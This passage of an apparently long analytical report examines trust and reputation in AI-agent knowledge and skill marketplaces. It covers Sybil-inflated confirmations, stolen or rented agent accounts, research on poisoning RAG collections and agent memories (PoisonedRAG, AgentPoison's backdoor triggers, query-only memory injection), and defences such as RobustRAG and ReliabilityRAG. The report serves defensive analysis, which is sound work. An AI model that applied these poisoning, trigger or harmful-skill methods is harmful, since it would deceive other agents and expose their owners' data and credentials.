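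The code also departs from the proposal, in which the lower level always keeps its copy when an entry moves up. The reviewed code transfers a locally saved entry to the team server the next time the agent starts, then deletes the local copy once the transfer succeeds. Since the server hides entries awaiting approval, the agent that found a fix may have to wait for a reviewer before it can retrieve it.

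### Why twenty confirmations may count as two

A confirmation shows that an agent found an entry, followed it and noticed nothing wrong, but the entry may still be false. An agent can follow bad advice for several steps, and may confirm it, before anything fails. The problem may also have gone away for an unrelated reason. If the supplier in the invoice example repairs its server while the agent is refreshing its certificate list, the agent will credit the refresh. Confirmed entries also rank higher, so more agents try them and confirm them again. The number of confirmations depends partly on how widely an entry has spread.

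Agents built on the same model make this worse because they make the same mistakes. Other copies of the model in Wilson's example would probably have chosen the same outdated components. If someone had posted a tip recommending one of those versions, and the old version still ran, twenty copies might well have confirmed it, but their agreement would have been little more evidence than a single copy's confirmation.

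A standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent judgements that a group of correlated ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of confirmations, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two agents, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average is likely to stray from the truth. If each judgement has variance σ², the average of n independent ones has variance σ²/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger:

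variance of the average = σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The effective number is the number of independent judgements that would give the same variance. With 20 confirmations and a correlation of 0.5, it is 20/10.5, or about 1.9.

| Confirmations | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 800 | 800 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

For a correlation ρ between 0 and 1, the effective number of confirmations stays below 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 20 confirmations to 800 adds almost nothing. In a Sybil attack, ρ is 1 because one principal decides what every identity reports, so any number of confirmations counts as one. cq's rule adds 0.1 for each confirmation, whatever the correlation.

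The formula assumes that all judgements are equally reliable, equally weighted and equally correlated. Real agents would form clusters, with high correlation among copies of one model and lower correlation between models. The correlation ρ describes errors, so it shouldn't include agreement between competent agents who endorse a true entry because it is true. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Measuring ρ would require giving many agents a set of entries already known to be true or false and seeing how often they make the same errors.

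### The project's replies

Mozilla.ai's designers anticipated the problem of dependent confirmations, so their design gives three agents from three independent organisations more weight than 800 agents from two. Whether this weighting is right depends on ρ. If errors are correlated within an organisation but not between organisations, the 800 agents are worth at most 2/ρ independent judgements, which is less than three only if ρ is above about 0.67. If the three organisations all use the same model, their confirmations are correlated too, and at ρ = 0.5 they are worth only 1.5 independent judgements.

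The design therefore also records the model family behind each confirmation and shows the breakdown to agents that search the store. That would be an improvement, but the published schema can't yet support it. A request to confirm an entry contains only the entry's identifier. A server can see which account's key came with the request, but the entry has no field for organisations or model families, so an agent that reads it can't tell 20 copies of one model from 20 different ones. Counting organisations would also help only if someone checked that they were real. Wilson suggests making it easy to confirm an entry and hard to introduce a new claim. That would discourage junk entries, but forged confirmations would still be easy to make.

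He is also wary of relying on deposits that contributors lose when their entries are bad. A rich company could treat lost deposits as an advertising cost and fill the commons with advice to use its own products. His design gives deposits less weight than independent confirmations and human review.

Human review is the strongest protection already in place, although it relies on the kind of authority that the launch post proposed replacing. Wilson concedes that reviewers can judge whether an entry looks correct, general and safe, but can't verify the original observation because they can't recreate the conditions in which the agent made it. He considers this acceptable because Stack Overflow and Wikipedia apply the same standard to human contributions. A reviewer would surely stop a tip that sends agents to a suspicious web address. But the password-stealing package does repair the connection,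 so a short, accurate description of the repair could easily pass.

Reviewers may also struggle to keep up. Wilson proposes showing them two or three entries at a time and letting only experienced contributors review. Reviewers would lose standing if other users often flagged the entries they had approved. Review would be equally strict for every contributor, which is a sensible defence against an attacker who posts good tips for months before a harmful one. But such an attacker could instead spend those months earning the right to review.

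The simplest defence is for agents not to act on confidence alone. cq's instructions tell agents to treat an entry's advice as a starting point and verify it, and warn that high confidence doesn't mean the advice is up to date. The agent in Wilson's example verified the advice by looking up the versions on GitHub, but under the current rule its confirmation added 0.1 to the entry's confidence, the same amount as a confirmation from an agent that had checked nothing.

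### Confirmation by use and by a reproducible test

Reports of use are a common basis for trust in agent knowledge. On Stack Overflow's service for agents, agents also report back after trying a post (Stack Overflow, 2026). An alternative is to attach a test that anyone can repeat. For the entry about GitHub's interface, the test would send a deliberately faulty request and check that the reply contains both a success code and an error message. It would take seconds to run, and the result would come from GitHub's server, regardless of what the contributor or other agents believed.

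A good test also compares results before and after the fix, which ordinary use doesn't do. In the invoice example, the test would start with a machine that has an old certificate list, show that the connection fails, refresh only the list and show that the connection now works. If the supplier had already repaired its server, the connection would succeed from the start, and the result wouldn't be evidence that the refresh helped.

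A test makes the number of confirmations much less important. A single test run by a party the marketplace trusts is better evidence than a thousand unexplained reports, and an attacker gains nothing by faking confirmations of a result that anyone can check. The marketplace could also repeat the test every week and withdraw the entry when it fails, instead of waiting for agents to run into trouble. Mistakes that agents share also matter less, as long as something outside the model decides the result. If the same model writes both the tip and the test, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

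Some useful knowledge is hard to test in this way. A service may fail only under heavy load or inside one company's network, and recreating those conditions could take more effort than the advice is worth. Reports from many agents are better than a test for finding fixes that work on most machines but fail on a few. A test also covers only what its author thought to check, so the password-stealing package would pass a test of the connection. The tests are themselves code from strangers, so the marketplace needs to run them on an isolated machine with no passwords on it.

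The two kinds of evidence could therefore be combined, using a repeatable test where that is practical and reports that describe the conditions of use where it is not. cq's schema has no standard field for a test. A contributor could describe one in an entry's text or add a custom field, but the confidence rule would not use the result.

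## Stack Overflow for Agents and the AGTP draft: trust based on identity

cq counts twenty confirmations from one owner's agents the same as twenty from strangers, because its entries don't show who is behind each agent. Two other designs start with the owner. Stack Overflow for Agents, run by the programming question-and-answer site, ties each agent to a person's existing account. The AGTP trust draft, a proposal for agents in general, sorts them into tiers according to how strongly someone has verified their identity.

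### An agent with an owner's name on it

Stack Overflow opened the service as a public beta on 10 June 2026. Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026) reports that questions on the original site fell from more than 200,000 a month in 2014 to under 10,000 by late 2025, as developers took simple problems to AI tools. On the new service, an agent searches for a known answer before it starts a task. If it finds none and solves the problem itself, it can post what it learned.

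Stack Overflow for Agents has three types of post. A Question describes an unsolved problem and what the agent has already tried. A TIL ("today I learned") records one fix in full, including the root cause. A Blueprint is a design pattern for a kind of system, and Stack Overflow sets the highest standard for these because one bad Blueprint can mislead every agent that builds such a system. PHP Architect's podcast episode *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato* describes agents as using TILs and Blueprints more than questions and answers.

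A developer claims an agent by logging in with a Stack Overflow account. The agent's profile then shows who registered it and that person's reputation. In the announcement's sample profile, the owner of an agent called JonnyFive has a reputation of 101. Tech Times reports that the login also links the owner's account to the agent's API credentials, the secret key the agent uses to identify itself to the service.

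Stack Overflow promises that an agent's accuracy will be "directly tied" to its owner's reputation, but its announcement gives no formula and lists no privileges for a high score. For now, the owner's reputation may be only a label that readers can take into account.

The announcement is clearer about how agents earn reputation. They earn it by verifying other agents' posts, not by writing their own. To verify a post, an agent tries it and reports what worked, what it had to change and under what conditions. This report is much more useful than a bare confirmation in cq. But an agent could earn reputation by reporting success on popular posts without trying them. If 90% of those posts work, it will be right 90% of the time, and its record will look much like an honest verifier's.

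Accounts differ on how posts are checked before publication. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* says that a human must approve each post. The announcement describes only a file of instructions that tells the agent to show its draft to its owner first. An attacker's agent can ignore the file, and even if it complies, the owner reviewing the draft is the attacker. Tech Times also mentions a code check before publication, but the announcement describes only verification afterwards, by agents and developers who try the post.

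EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reported in October that agents were being created at up to ten times the earlier rate, partly because of a ChatGPT plugin. This does not necessarily mean ten times as many owners, since the announcement sets no limit on how many agents one person may claim. The reputation of the humans behind the agents is also ageing, because the original site gets so few new questions that recent developers have had little chance to earn reputation there. A low score may therefore only show that someone started late.

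### Three tiers in the AGTP draft

AGTP is a proposed protocol for communication between agents. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) describes how agents would establish and report one another's trustworthiness. Hood posted it as an individual informational draft with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not adopted it, and Hood calls it an early working draft with placeholders. The version of 30 October 2026 expires in May 2027.

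| Tier | Identity check | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Verified | A domain, a public log, or a domain plus a blockchain address | Anything the protocol allows, including payments and work with other organisations |
| 2, Org-asserted | None: the owner names an organisation without proof | Search documents and knowledge, with a visible warning; more if it has a separate certificate |
| 3, Experimental | None | Run in development and testing only |

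The three routes to Tier 1 prove different things, although the draft treats them as equally strong. On the first route, the owner proves control of a web domain by publishing a code in the domain's settings. This links the agent to whoever controls the domain, which may be a well-known company. The second route doesn't require a domain. The platform that registers the agent enters the agent's record in a public log, where anyone can check that it exists. The third route requires both a domain and a signature from a blockchain address. Every Tier 1 agent also needs a certificate signed by a certificate authority, so what a log entry reveals about the owner probably depends on what that authority checked.

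None of these requirements limits how many agents one owner may register. Someone with a single domain could apparently register a thousand Tier 1 agents, and a reader would have to notice that they share an owner.

The draft also leaves a gap in how other agents learn an agent's tier. If the agent's identity document states a tier, the server uses that value even when the registration record has a different one. The server should then repeat the tier in a header on every reply, and the draft lets other agents act on the header without opening the document. An agent that relies on the header could therefore treat an unverified agent as Tier 1, though it could catch the false claim by checking the registration record and its issuer's key.

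### A separate score for behaviour

An AGTP agent can also have a trust score from 0 to 1 that describes its behaviour. The draft says to evaluate this score separately from the tier. For example, a Tier 1 agent that has behaved badly might score 0.30, while a Tier 2 agent with no verified identity might score 0.85.

An authority called the issuer computes the score and signs it with the time of calculation. Hood compares issuers to credit bureaus such as Experian. Several issuers may score the same agent, each with its own formula, and readers decide which ones to believe.

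The June 2026 version of the draft lists five dimensions that can feed into the score:

- provenance, or how strong the evidence of identity is;
- attestation, or technical evidence about how the agent ran;
- behavioural history, which includes breaches of its permissions or budget and its time in service;
- peer reputation;
- compliance with the rules that govern it.

In Hood's example, an agent has values of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.85 on four of these dimensions, no value for peer reputation, and a total score of 0.78. The plain average of the four values is 0.825, but issuers may weight the dimensions as they like.

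None of the dimensions directly measures whether the information an agent publishes is correct. Whoever wrote the password-stealing package in the invoice example could use an agent that stays within its permissions and budget and has an excellent behavioural history. Peer reputation might eventually expose the agent, but the draft doesn't define that dimension. Provenance also makes a score meant to measure behaviour depend partly on identity. Hood advises issuers to let low provenance dominate the total, so it is hard to see how an unverified agent would reach 0.85.

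The draft recommends that a score be at most 24 hours old for a simple search, five minutes old for an action that changes an outside system, and 30 seconds old for a purchase. But the June version calls for issuers to refresh the scores of agents that make purchases just once every five minutes. At that rate, a score would be recent enough for a purchase only a tenth of the time. The timestamp also shows only when the issuer calculated the score, so a score calculated ten seconds ago may be based on month-old evidence.

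Hood concedes that the protocol can't prevent a compromised issuer from giving any score to any agent under its authority. He suggests consulting several independent issuers, but readers still have to decide which ones to trust at the start, as with EigenTrust's seeds.

### What an identity check is good for

Identity checks would help against the eight forged reports in the invoice example, because a store can count all accounts linked to the same login or domain as one opinion. The store could identify each owner by a permanent code instead of publishing their name.

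A check also makes someone accountable, because the store knows whom to ban and a victim may know whom to sue. How much this deters an attacker depends on what they have to lose. A developer who has built a reputation on Stack Overflow over ten years would hesitate to risk it on a bad package, but someone with a reputation of 101 has little to lose. A verified company may be a shell company in a country where nobody will pursue it.

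Neither effect makes an entry correct. The author of the downgrade tip was honest, and verifying their identity would not have made the old library work with the supplier's new server.

Someone also has to run the checks, and no one can enforce one identity per owner in what Reid and colleagues call open environments, where agents meet on public infrastructure with no central governing authority. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other safeguards depend on.

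### Eighty-eight agents per owner

In January 2026, researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz found that anyone could access Moltbook's database. Their report, *Hacking Moltbook*, counts about 17,000 owners behind the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. A simple script could register millions more because the site didn't limit the rate of registration. The site also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so people could post as agents themselves.

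The 17,000 are owner accounts, so the number of people may be lower if some people had several accounts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* gives the same ratio but cites Wiz, so it does not independently confirm the ratio.

Suppose 880 agents on such a site confirm a tip. At the average ratio of 88 agents per person, they could belong to ten people. They could also belong to 880 people with one agent each, since an average doesn't show how many agents each person has. The number of confirmations is the same in both cases, so a marketplace has to group agents by owner before counting confirmations.

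Karma may be no better. KingMolt, an account in Wiz's report, had more than 500,000 karma points and 18 followers. Wiz doesn't explain the difference, but it seems unlikely that an ordinary audience produced that score.

### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

As Friedman and Resnick showed, a community whose members can change names freely has to treat newcomers poorly. In simplified form, being new has to cost enough that a cheat gains nothing by betraying the community once and returning under another name:

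cost of being new ≥ gain from one betrayal

Honest newcomers also face the fee or period of distrust, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. If identities were permanent, the community could punish the cheats and welcome everyone else.

Distrusting newcomers may discourage someone from inflating a rating, but on its own it is unlikely to stop a theft. If the passwords on a company's machine are worth $5,000 to a thief, being new would have to cost at least $5,000 to remove the profit, and hardly anyone would accept that just to share a tip. Distrust also hurts the store's readers, since a new contributor may be the first to notice that the supplier has changed its server.

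AGTP puts new agents at fairly little disadvantage. It recommends starting them with a score between 0.40 and 0.60, so the Tier 1 agent with a score of 0.30 would raise its score by registering again. Someone checking the score could catch this by looking at the agent's time in service or at its owner's other agents.

### The price of 1,000 identities

A marketplace can make new accounts costly in several ways. The table compares them using invented but plausible prices, assuming that the deposit earns no interest and that the attacker could earn 5% a year on the money elsewhere.

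| Requirement | Cost of 1,000 identities | Honest users it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Account at least 30 days old | A 30-day wait and some upkeep | Anyone new, including people with urgent news |
| $5 fee | $5,000 | People with little money or no accepted means of payment |
| $50 deposit for a month | About $208 in lost interest, plus $50 for each account caught | People who can't spare $50 or fear losing it over an honest mistake |
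| Proof of personhood | $20,000, if people rent out theirs for $20 | People without the right document or device, and those who object to the check |

Account age is the weakest of these, because a thousand accounts can age at the same time. It slows down an attacker who has just lost all their accounts, but a patient attacker will already have other aged accounts in reserve.

A deposit costs an attacker little if the marketplace rarely catches anyone. The expected cost of the $50 deposit is about $0.21 in lost interest, plus $50 multiplied by the chance of losing it. The deposit therefore costs more than the $5 fee only if the marketplace catches at least about one account in ten. Victims of the password-stealing package may not notice for months, and its author could withdraw the deposit before then. Someone also has to decide which entries deserve a penalty, and mistakes would do the most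 harm to contributors with little money.

AgentVouch, a small skill marketplace, describes its highest reputation scores as "Well-established, significant stake". This label combines two different qualities, since a rich stranger can put up a stake on the first day but can't buy a long record as easily. The site also reports an author's bond and the total money at risk as separate figures, which agents would do well to use.

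Proof of personhood is a credential that each human can obtain only once, ideally without revealing their name. It comes closest to the once-per-community identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed. Self Protocol's *Verify Agents* is a skill for checking whether an agent has such proof of a human behind it and for detecting Sybils. A marketplace could give each person one vote and still allow them many agents. Company agents complicate this, because a firm with 5,000 employees could present itself as one principal or collect 5,000 human credentials.

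All these barriers work better against mass attacks than small ones. The eight accounts behind the harmful package would cost $40 in fees or $160 in rented credentials, which is too little to deter a thief hoping for $5,000.

### Stolen, rented and sold accounts

These requirements apply to the person who opens an account, but someone else may control it later. On Moltbook, the open database exposed every agent's key, so anyone could take over any account, including those with high karma, with a single request. Wiz's researchers could also edit existing posts, even after the site's first fix stopped outsiders from reading the sensitive tables. An attacker could have put harmful instructions into a popular post without building any reputation. Moltbook fixed the flaws within hours of Wiz's first message.

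Few sites leave their whole database open, but agents are still easy targets for theft because they work unattended and often keep their keys on the machine where they run. The package in the invoice example could steal each victim's key to Stack Overflow for Agents and use it to post a report verifying the package. A hundred victims would provide a hundred good reports, linked to a hundred real and unconnected owners. Grouping agents by owner wouldn't expose these reports, and fees, deposits and proof of personhood wouldn't stop them, because the victims would already have met those requirements.

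Rented accounts are harder to detect than stolen ones, whose owners may notice the theft and want their accounts back. The owner of a rented account keeps the key and posts whatever the customer pays for, so nobody complains and the owner can pass any repeat identity check.

The buyer of an account also gets its record. A seller who is leaving the marketplace has no use for a good reputation, while a buyer planning one theft can pay almost as much as the theft will bring in. The more weight a marketplace gives to established accounts, the more they are worth to such a buyer. Domains are also easy to buy, so the buyer of a lapsed domain might be able to register AGTP agents under the previous owner's name. The June version of the draft defers the procedure for withdrawing Tier 1 status when an owner loses control of a domain.

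A marketplace can make stolen and bought accounts less valuable by reducing their standing after a suspicious change, such as a new key or a sudden run of posts on a subject new to the account. This would also penalise honest owners who replace a laptop or change jobs, and it wouldn't address rented accounts. Keys that expire within hours limit the damage from theft, although an agent that runs unattended still has to store the credential it uses to get the next key.

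## Poisoned entries: experiments on knowledge bases and agent memories

A stolen or fake account does harm only when other agents read its posts and act on them. Researchers have measured how often this happens, in document collections and in agents' memories of earlier tasks. Most of the experiments concern retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which lets a language model answer from texts outside its training data.

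### Store, retrieve, answer

In RAG, the developer first stores a collection of texts and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts on the same subject get similar vectors. When a question arrives, a program called the retriever converts it in the same way and picks the texts, often five or ten, whose vectors are most similar. The model then reads those texts along with the question and writes an answer. Many agent memories work the same way, except that the stored texts are records of past tasks and the result may be an action.

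*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retriever must select it for the attacker's chosen question, and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question is very easy to retrieve but contains no false answer, while a convincing false statement may be worded too differently from the question to be retrieved. Each planted text in the experiments therefore has two parts, one for each condition.

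### Five planted texts among millions

Zou and colleagues attacked three collections, two taken from Wikipedia and one from web pages. For each collection, they chose 100 questions with short factual answers, picked a wrong answer to each question, and planted five texts supporting it. In the harder version of the test, the attacker couldn't read the collection or query the retriever or the model. The table gives the results for that version with Google's PaLM 2 model.

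| Collection | Genuine texts | Share of retrieved texts that were planted | Questions that got the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 91% |

The size of the collection gave almost no protection, because a planted text competes only with texts relevant to the same question. Retrieval and the false claim both mattered, however. The retriever always selected planted texts that only repeated the question, but the attack then worked on at most 6% of questions. On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, the retriever often missed texts that contained only the false claim, so the attack worked on 69% and 57% of questions. On HotpotQA, the false claim alone worked every time, apparently because it was already close enough to the question.

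The test favoured the attacker because the system retrieved five texts, as many as the attacker had planted, so the model usually read nothing else. When the system retrieved more than five, the extra texts had to be genuine and the attack's success rate fell. Retrieving more texts may not be a reliable fix, though, because *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows the attacker only one planted text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks. Retrieving more also doesn't help when few genuine texts exist. The store in the invoice example had three entries for the error message, and agents most need advice about rare errors.

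### Poison in an agent's memory

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, attacked agents by planting records in their stored experience. These records have no effect until a user's request contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. The attack used 20 records among 23,000 in a driving agent's memory, 4 among 10,000 passages used by a question-answering agent, and 2 among 700 in the memory of an agent that handles health records. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point on average, so an owner's routine tests would probably miss the attack.

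The abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, but this matches the share of tests in which every retrieved record was planted (81.2%). The attacker achieved the intended final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6% of tests, and even this number may include failures that the poison didn't cause. In one set-up, a rival attack filled the question-answering agent's search results with planted records in only 2.8% of tests but still had a final success rate of 44.4%. A few planted records among genuine ones may often be enough, but some of the "successes" could also be ordinary mistakes, because that agent answered only about 60% of questions correctly when nobody attacked it.

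An attacker needs write access to the store, and the trigger must appear in the victim's request. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for assuming direct access to an agent or its memory. This criticism is fair for private memories but weaker for knowledge marketplaces, where anyone may be able to add entries. An error message could also serve as a natural trigger, because every agent with the same fault searches for the same words.

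*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary user can poison a memory that all of an agent's users share. The attacker asks questions that contain a false premise, for example that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's name. The agent works the premise into its reasoning and saves the result. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve the saved result and look up the wrong prescription.

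Across three kinds of agent running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attack queries produced a poisoned record, and 76.8% of later queries about the chosen subject gave the wrong result the attacker intended. This success rate ranged from 57% on one health database to 98.9% for a shopping agent. Attack queries made up a large share of the traffic, with 10 to 15 mixed into 30 to 50 ordinary ones. Raising the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100 cut the success rate from 68.9% to 31.1% on the first health database, but the rate stayed above 80% on a second health database and for the shopping agent.

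The usual checks are unreliable against this attack. In the general design that Dong and colleagues describe, a user's feedback decides whether the agent keeps a record, but here the user is the attacker. They also had GPT-4o screen incoming queries. A check written for this attack caught 261 of 270 attack queries on the health databases but none of the 225 aimed at the other two agents. A general check for "any potential risk" caught 82 of those 225, but it also flagged 34 of 50 honest queries on one health database. Dong and colleagues add that several attackers working together could get around a limit on queries per user. One attacker with several accounts could do the same, so accounts that are easy to create are a problem for agent memories as well as for ratings.

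These success rates come from models released between 2023 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to the exact rates on current models. Many agents also now save only selected facts. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that earlier attacks fail against such memories, and presents an attack designed to survive the selection. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which text enters an agent's memory and six classes of attack on them. It finds that agents that save and retrieve more readily are easier to exploit. Existing defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document for the model that reads it) don't cover these attacks.

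*MemoryDojo* (2026) is a benchmark for the case closest to a marketplace. The attacker changes one tool result in one session, and the agent's own memory system may save the poisoned content and retrieve it in later sessions, where the attacker changes nothing. Marketplace entries also reach the agent as tool results. An agent that reads a poisoned entry may save its claim in its private notes, which it searches first the next time. A stranger's claim has then moved from the public store to the most trusted one without anyone's approval, and the note may no longer show who made the claim or how the marketplace scored it.

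### Answering from each passage separately

Ordinary RAG gives the model all the retrieved passages at once, so a single planted passage can affect how the model treats the others. RobustRAG, the defence in Xiang, Wu and colleagues' *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. One version counts how many answers contain each keyword and drops the rare keywords. The model then writes its final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. A planted passage can add at most one to any keyword's count, however cleverly it is worded.

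This limit lets Xiang and colleagues calculate a certified accuracy, the share of questions the system will answer correctly whatever the attacker writes. They assume the attacker controls one passage in ten and knows everything about the defence. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the keyword version had a certified accuracy of 38% with the small model Mistral-7B. Its accuracy without an attack was 71%, compared with 69% for undefended RAG.

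The 38% is a minimum, and the defence did much better against real attacks. Prompt injection and the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 37% to 100% of questions without the defence and on at most 15% with it. Answering took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long with the defence. The increase is much less than tenfold because each of the ten separate runs reads only one passage.

The protection weakens as the number of planted passages grows, and the certified accuracy reaches zero when five of the ten are planted. With the settings used for short questions, a keyword needs to appear in only two of ten answers, so two planted passages that agree can add a false keyword to the list, although they can't remove the true one. Chen and colleagues point out that this kind of defence hardly helps against their attack, which often fills all the search results. Xiang and colleagues leave questions that need information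 from several passages for later work. Many repairs raise such questions because their steps are explained in separate entries.

### Giving reliable sources more weight

RobustRAG ignores a passage's search ranking and date, because attackers can manipulate both. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) instead treats a high ranking as at least some evidence of reliability, because search engines have spent more than two decades defending their rankings against manipulation.

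ReliabilityRAG also begins by having a model answer from each passage separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system selects the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked passages. The first model writes the final answer from that group alone. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions under prompt injection, with GPT-4o-mini and ten passages.

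| Method | No attack | Top-ranked passage planted | Lowest-ranked passage planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG's advantage over RobustRAG was larger for long answers, which lose a lot of information when a system reduces them to keywords. With no attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80 out of 100 on short biographies, and RobustRAG scored 61.

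Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the passages are planted, the chance that one gets into the chosen group shrinks rapidly as the number of passages grows. The proof requires the comparison model to make few errors, and fewer as passages are added. With eight honest passages, the model must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than 6.25% of the time. With forty, the limit is 1.25%. The model they used labels about 91% of pairs correctly on a standard test. Only some of its errors are false contradictions, but it could still easily exceed that limit.

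The method also works only if the planted answer contradicts the honest ones. Shen and colleagues consider this a safe assumption, since an attacker wants a different result from the one honest passages support. But "install this package" and "update the certificate list" can both be sensible fixes for a broken connection. The comparison model might find no contradiction between them and leave the password-stealing package in the group.

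Checking every possible group takes milliseconds for up to about 20 passages, but the number of groups doubles with each extra passage. For larger searches, ReliabilityRAG draws small random samples of passages, favouring reliable ones, and combines the answers from the samples. In the tests it drew 20 pairs from 50 passages, and each passage had 90% of the weight of the one ranked just above it. On average, the top passage appears in about four of the 20 pairs, while the bottom one has about a 2% chance of appearing in any of them. This explains the results with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, where accuracy stayed at 72% when the attacker planted the bottom passage but fell to 54% with the top one. For the same reason, the system would almost never read a correct passage at the bottom of the list.

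### Six planted passages out of ten

Reliability weights can also help against Sybil attacks. Suppose an agent asks whether the certificate package from the invoice example is safe, and retrieves ten passages. Six, all from new accounts belonging to the package's author, describe it as safe. The other four, from authors the marketplace trusts, describe it as unsafe. The agent adds up the reliability weights on each side.

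| Case | Weight for "safe" | Weight for "unsafe" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every passage counts 1 | 6 | 4 | Wrong |
| Newcomers count 0.2, trusted authors 1 | 1.2 | 4 | Right |
| The attacker also captures one trusted account | 2.2 | 3 | Right |
| The attacker captures two trusted accounts | 3.2 | 2 | Wrong |
| Newcomers' passages take nine of the ten places | 1.8 | 1 | Wrong |

A simple majority vote fails once the attacker has six passages. ReliabilityRAG's grouping method would also fail, because the six passages agree with one another and form the largest group, and the method uses ranking only to break ties.

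With weights, the honest side leads by 2.8. Capturing one trusted account cuts the lead to 0.8, because it moves a weight of 1 from the honest side to the attacker's. The attacker would need ten more newcomers' passages to cut the lead as much. The weights therefore help much less against stolen or purchased accounts than against invented ones. If ReliabilityRAG's sampling method drew 20 pairs with these weights, about 12 would contain only honest passages before the capture and about seven afterwards.

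The result also depends on whether the marketplace counts every passage or counts each account once. If the captured account wrote three of the seven planted passages, the seven would have a total weight of 3 + 4 × 0.2 = 3.8, enough to outweigh the three remaining honest authors. Counting each account only once per question prevents this.

The problem in the last row of the table is harder to fix, because the weights take effect only after the retriever has chosen the ten passages. Newcomers win if they hold n of the ten places and 0.2n > 10 − n, which requires n to be at least nine. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, planted texts took nearly every place. A marketplace could reserve most of the places for trusted authors, or apply the weights when it ranks entries for retrieval.

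Either approach makes it harder for honest newcomers to correct old advice. If four trusted authors still recommend the outdated downgrade, more than 20 newcomers would have to disagree before the result changed. Giving newcomers a low weight is therefore safer for security questions than for questions about what currently works.

### Ranking, moderation and later correction

None of these attack experiments includes a working reputation system. The retrievers in the tests by Zou, Chen, Dong and their colleagues select texts by similarity alone. In cq, confidence also affects the ranking, so a planted entry would rank lower until the attacker's other accounts confirmed it. The measured success rates are probably too high for a marketplace where accounts and confirmations are hard to get, and more accurate where both are easy to get. Shen and colleagues test planted passages at different ranks,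 but they placed them by hand, so their results don't show how hard it would be for an attacker to reach the top.

The experiments also leave out human moderation. Zou and colleagues tried automatic defences, such as rewording the question and looking for unnatural text, and found them insufficient. A human reviewer might well notice five new entries that all answer the same question in the same way, but a single planted entry would look much more ordinary. This is one reason attacks that need only one entry are more worrying for a marketplace with reviewers.

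The experiments also measure the attack before anyone can correct the false entry. In a real store, an agent that follows false advice may see it fail and report it, and after enough reports the entry would drop out of the results. This should work for advice that fails visibly, but not for the password-stealing package. Correction may also come too late. Dong and colleagues note that letting old memories fade doesn't stop their attack, because the attacker can plant a record just before the victim asks.

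Even a quick correction may come too late for agents that have already saved the advice in their own notes. To reach them, the marketplace would need to record which agents retrieved each entry and notify those agents when it withdraws the entry. Each agent would also have to store the entry's identifier with its note so that it could find and delete the note. These records would also show the marketplace what every company's agents had been searching for, which some owners would not accept.

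## Skill marketplaces: popularity as a borrowed sign of trust

A harmful skill is even harder to withdraw than a bad tip, because it may already have acted on its user's machine. In 2026, attackers published harmful skills on two major marketplaces, ClawHub and skills.sh. A security firm also got a test skill into a popular collection to see how many agents it would reach. All three cases depended on signs of trust that had little to do with the skill itself.

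### What installing a skill allows

A skill often contains program code as well as written instructions. According to The Hacker News (2026), an agent follows the instructions with roughly the authority of a request from its user. In the invoice example, a skill might tell the agent how to log in to the supplier's site, which files to download and where to save them. It might also tell the agent to install other software, so installing one skill can bring in code from several more strangers.

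The skill's author therefore directs an agent that holds someone else's permissions. If the agent can read its owner's email and run commands, the author can instruct it to do both. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill's logic from the agent's authority. A harmful skill can use any account where the agent is already logged in. The model may refuse an instruction that looks dangerous, but many legitimate skills also need to run commands or use passwords.

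### What the signs of trust measure

ClawHub serves OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. The cloud company Vercel runs skills.sh, which has more than a million skills, according to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. Most users can't read and judge every skill they might want, so they rely on the information next to each listing.

| Sign | What it measures | What it leaves out |
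|---|---|---|
| Downloads or installs | How often someone fetched a copy | How many people did so, and whether the skill worked |
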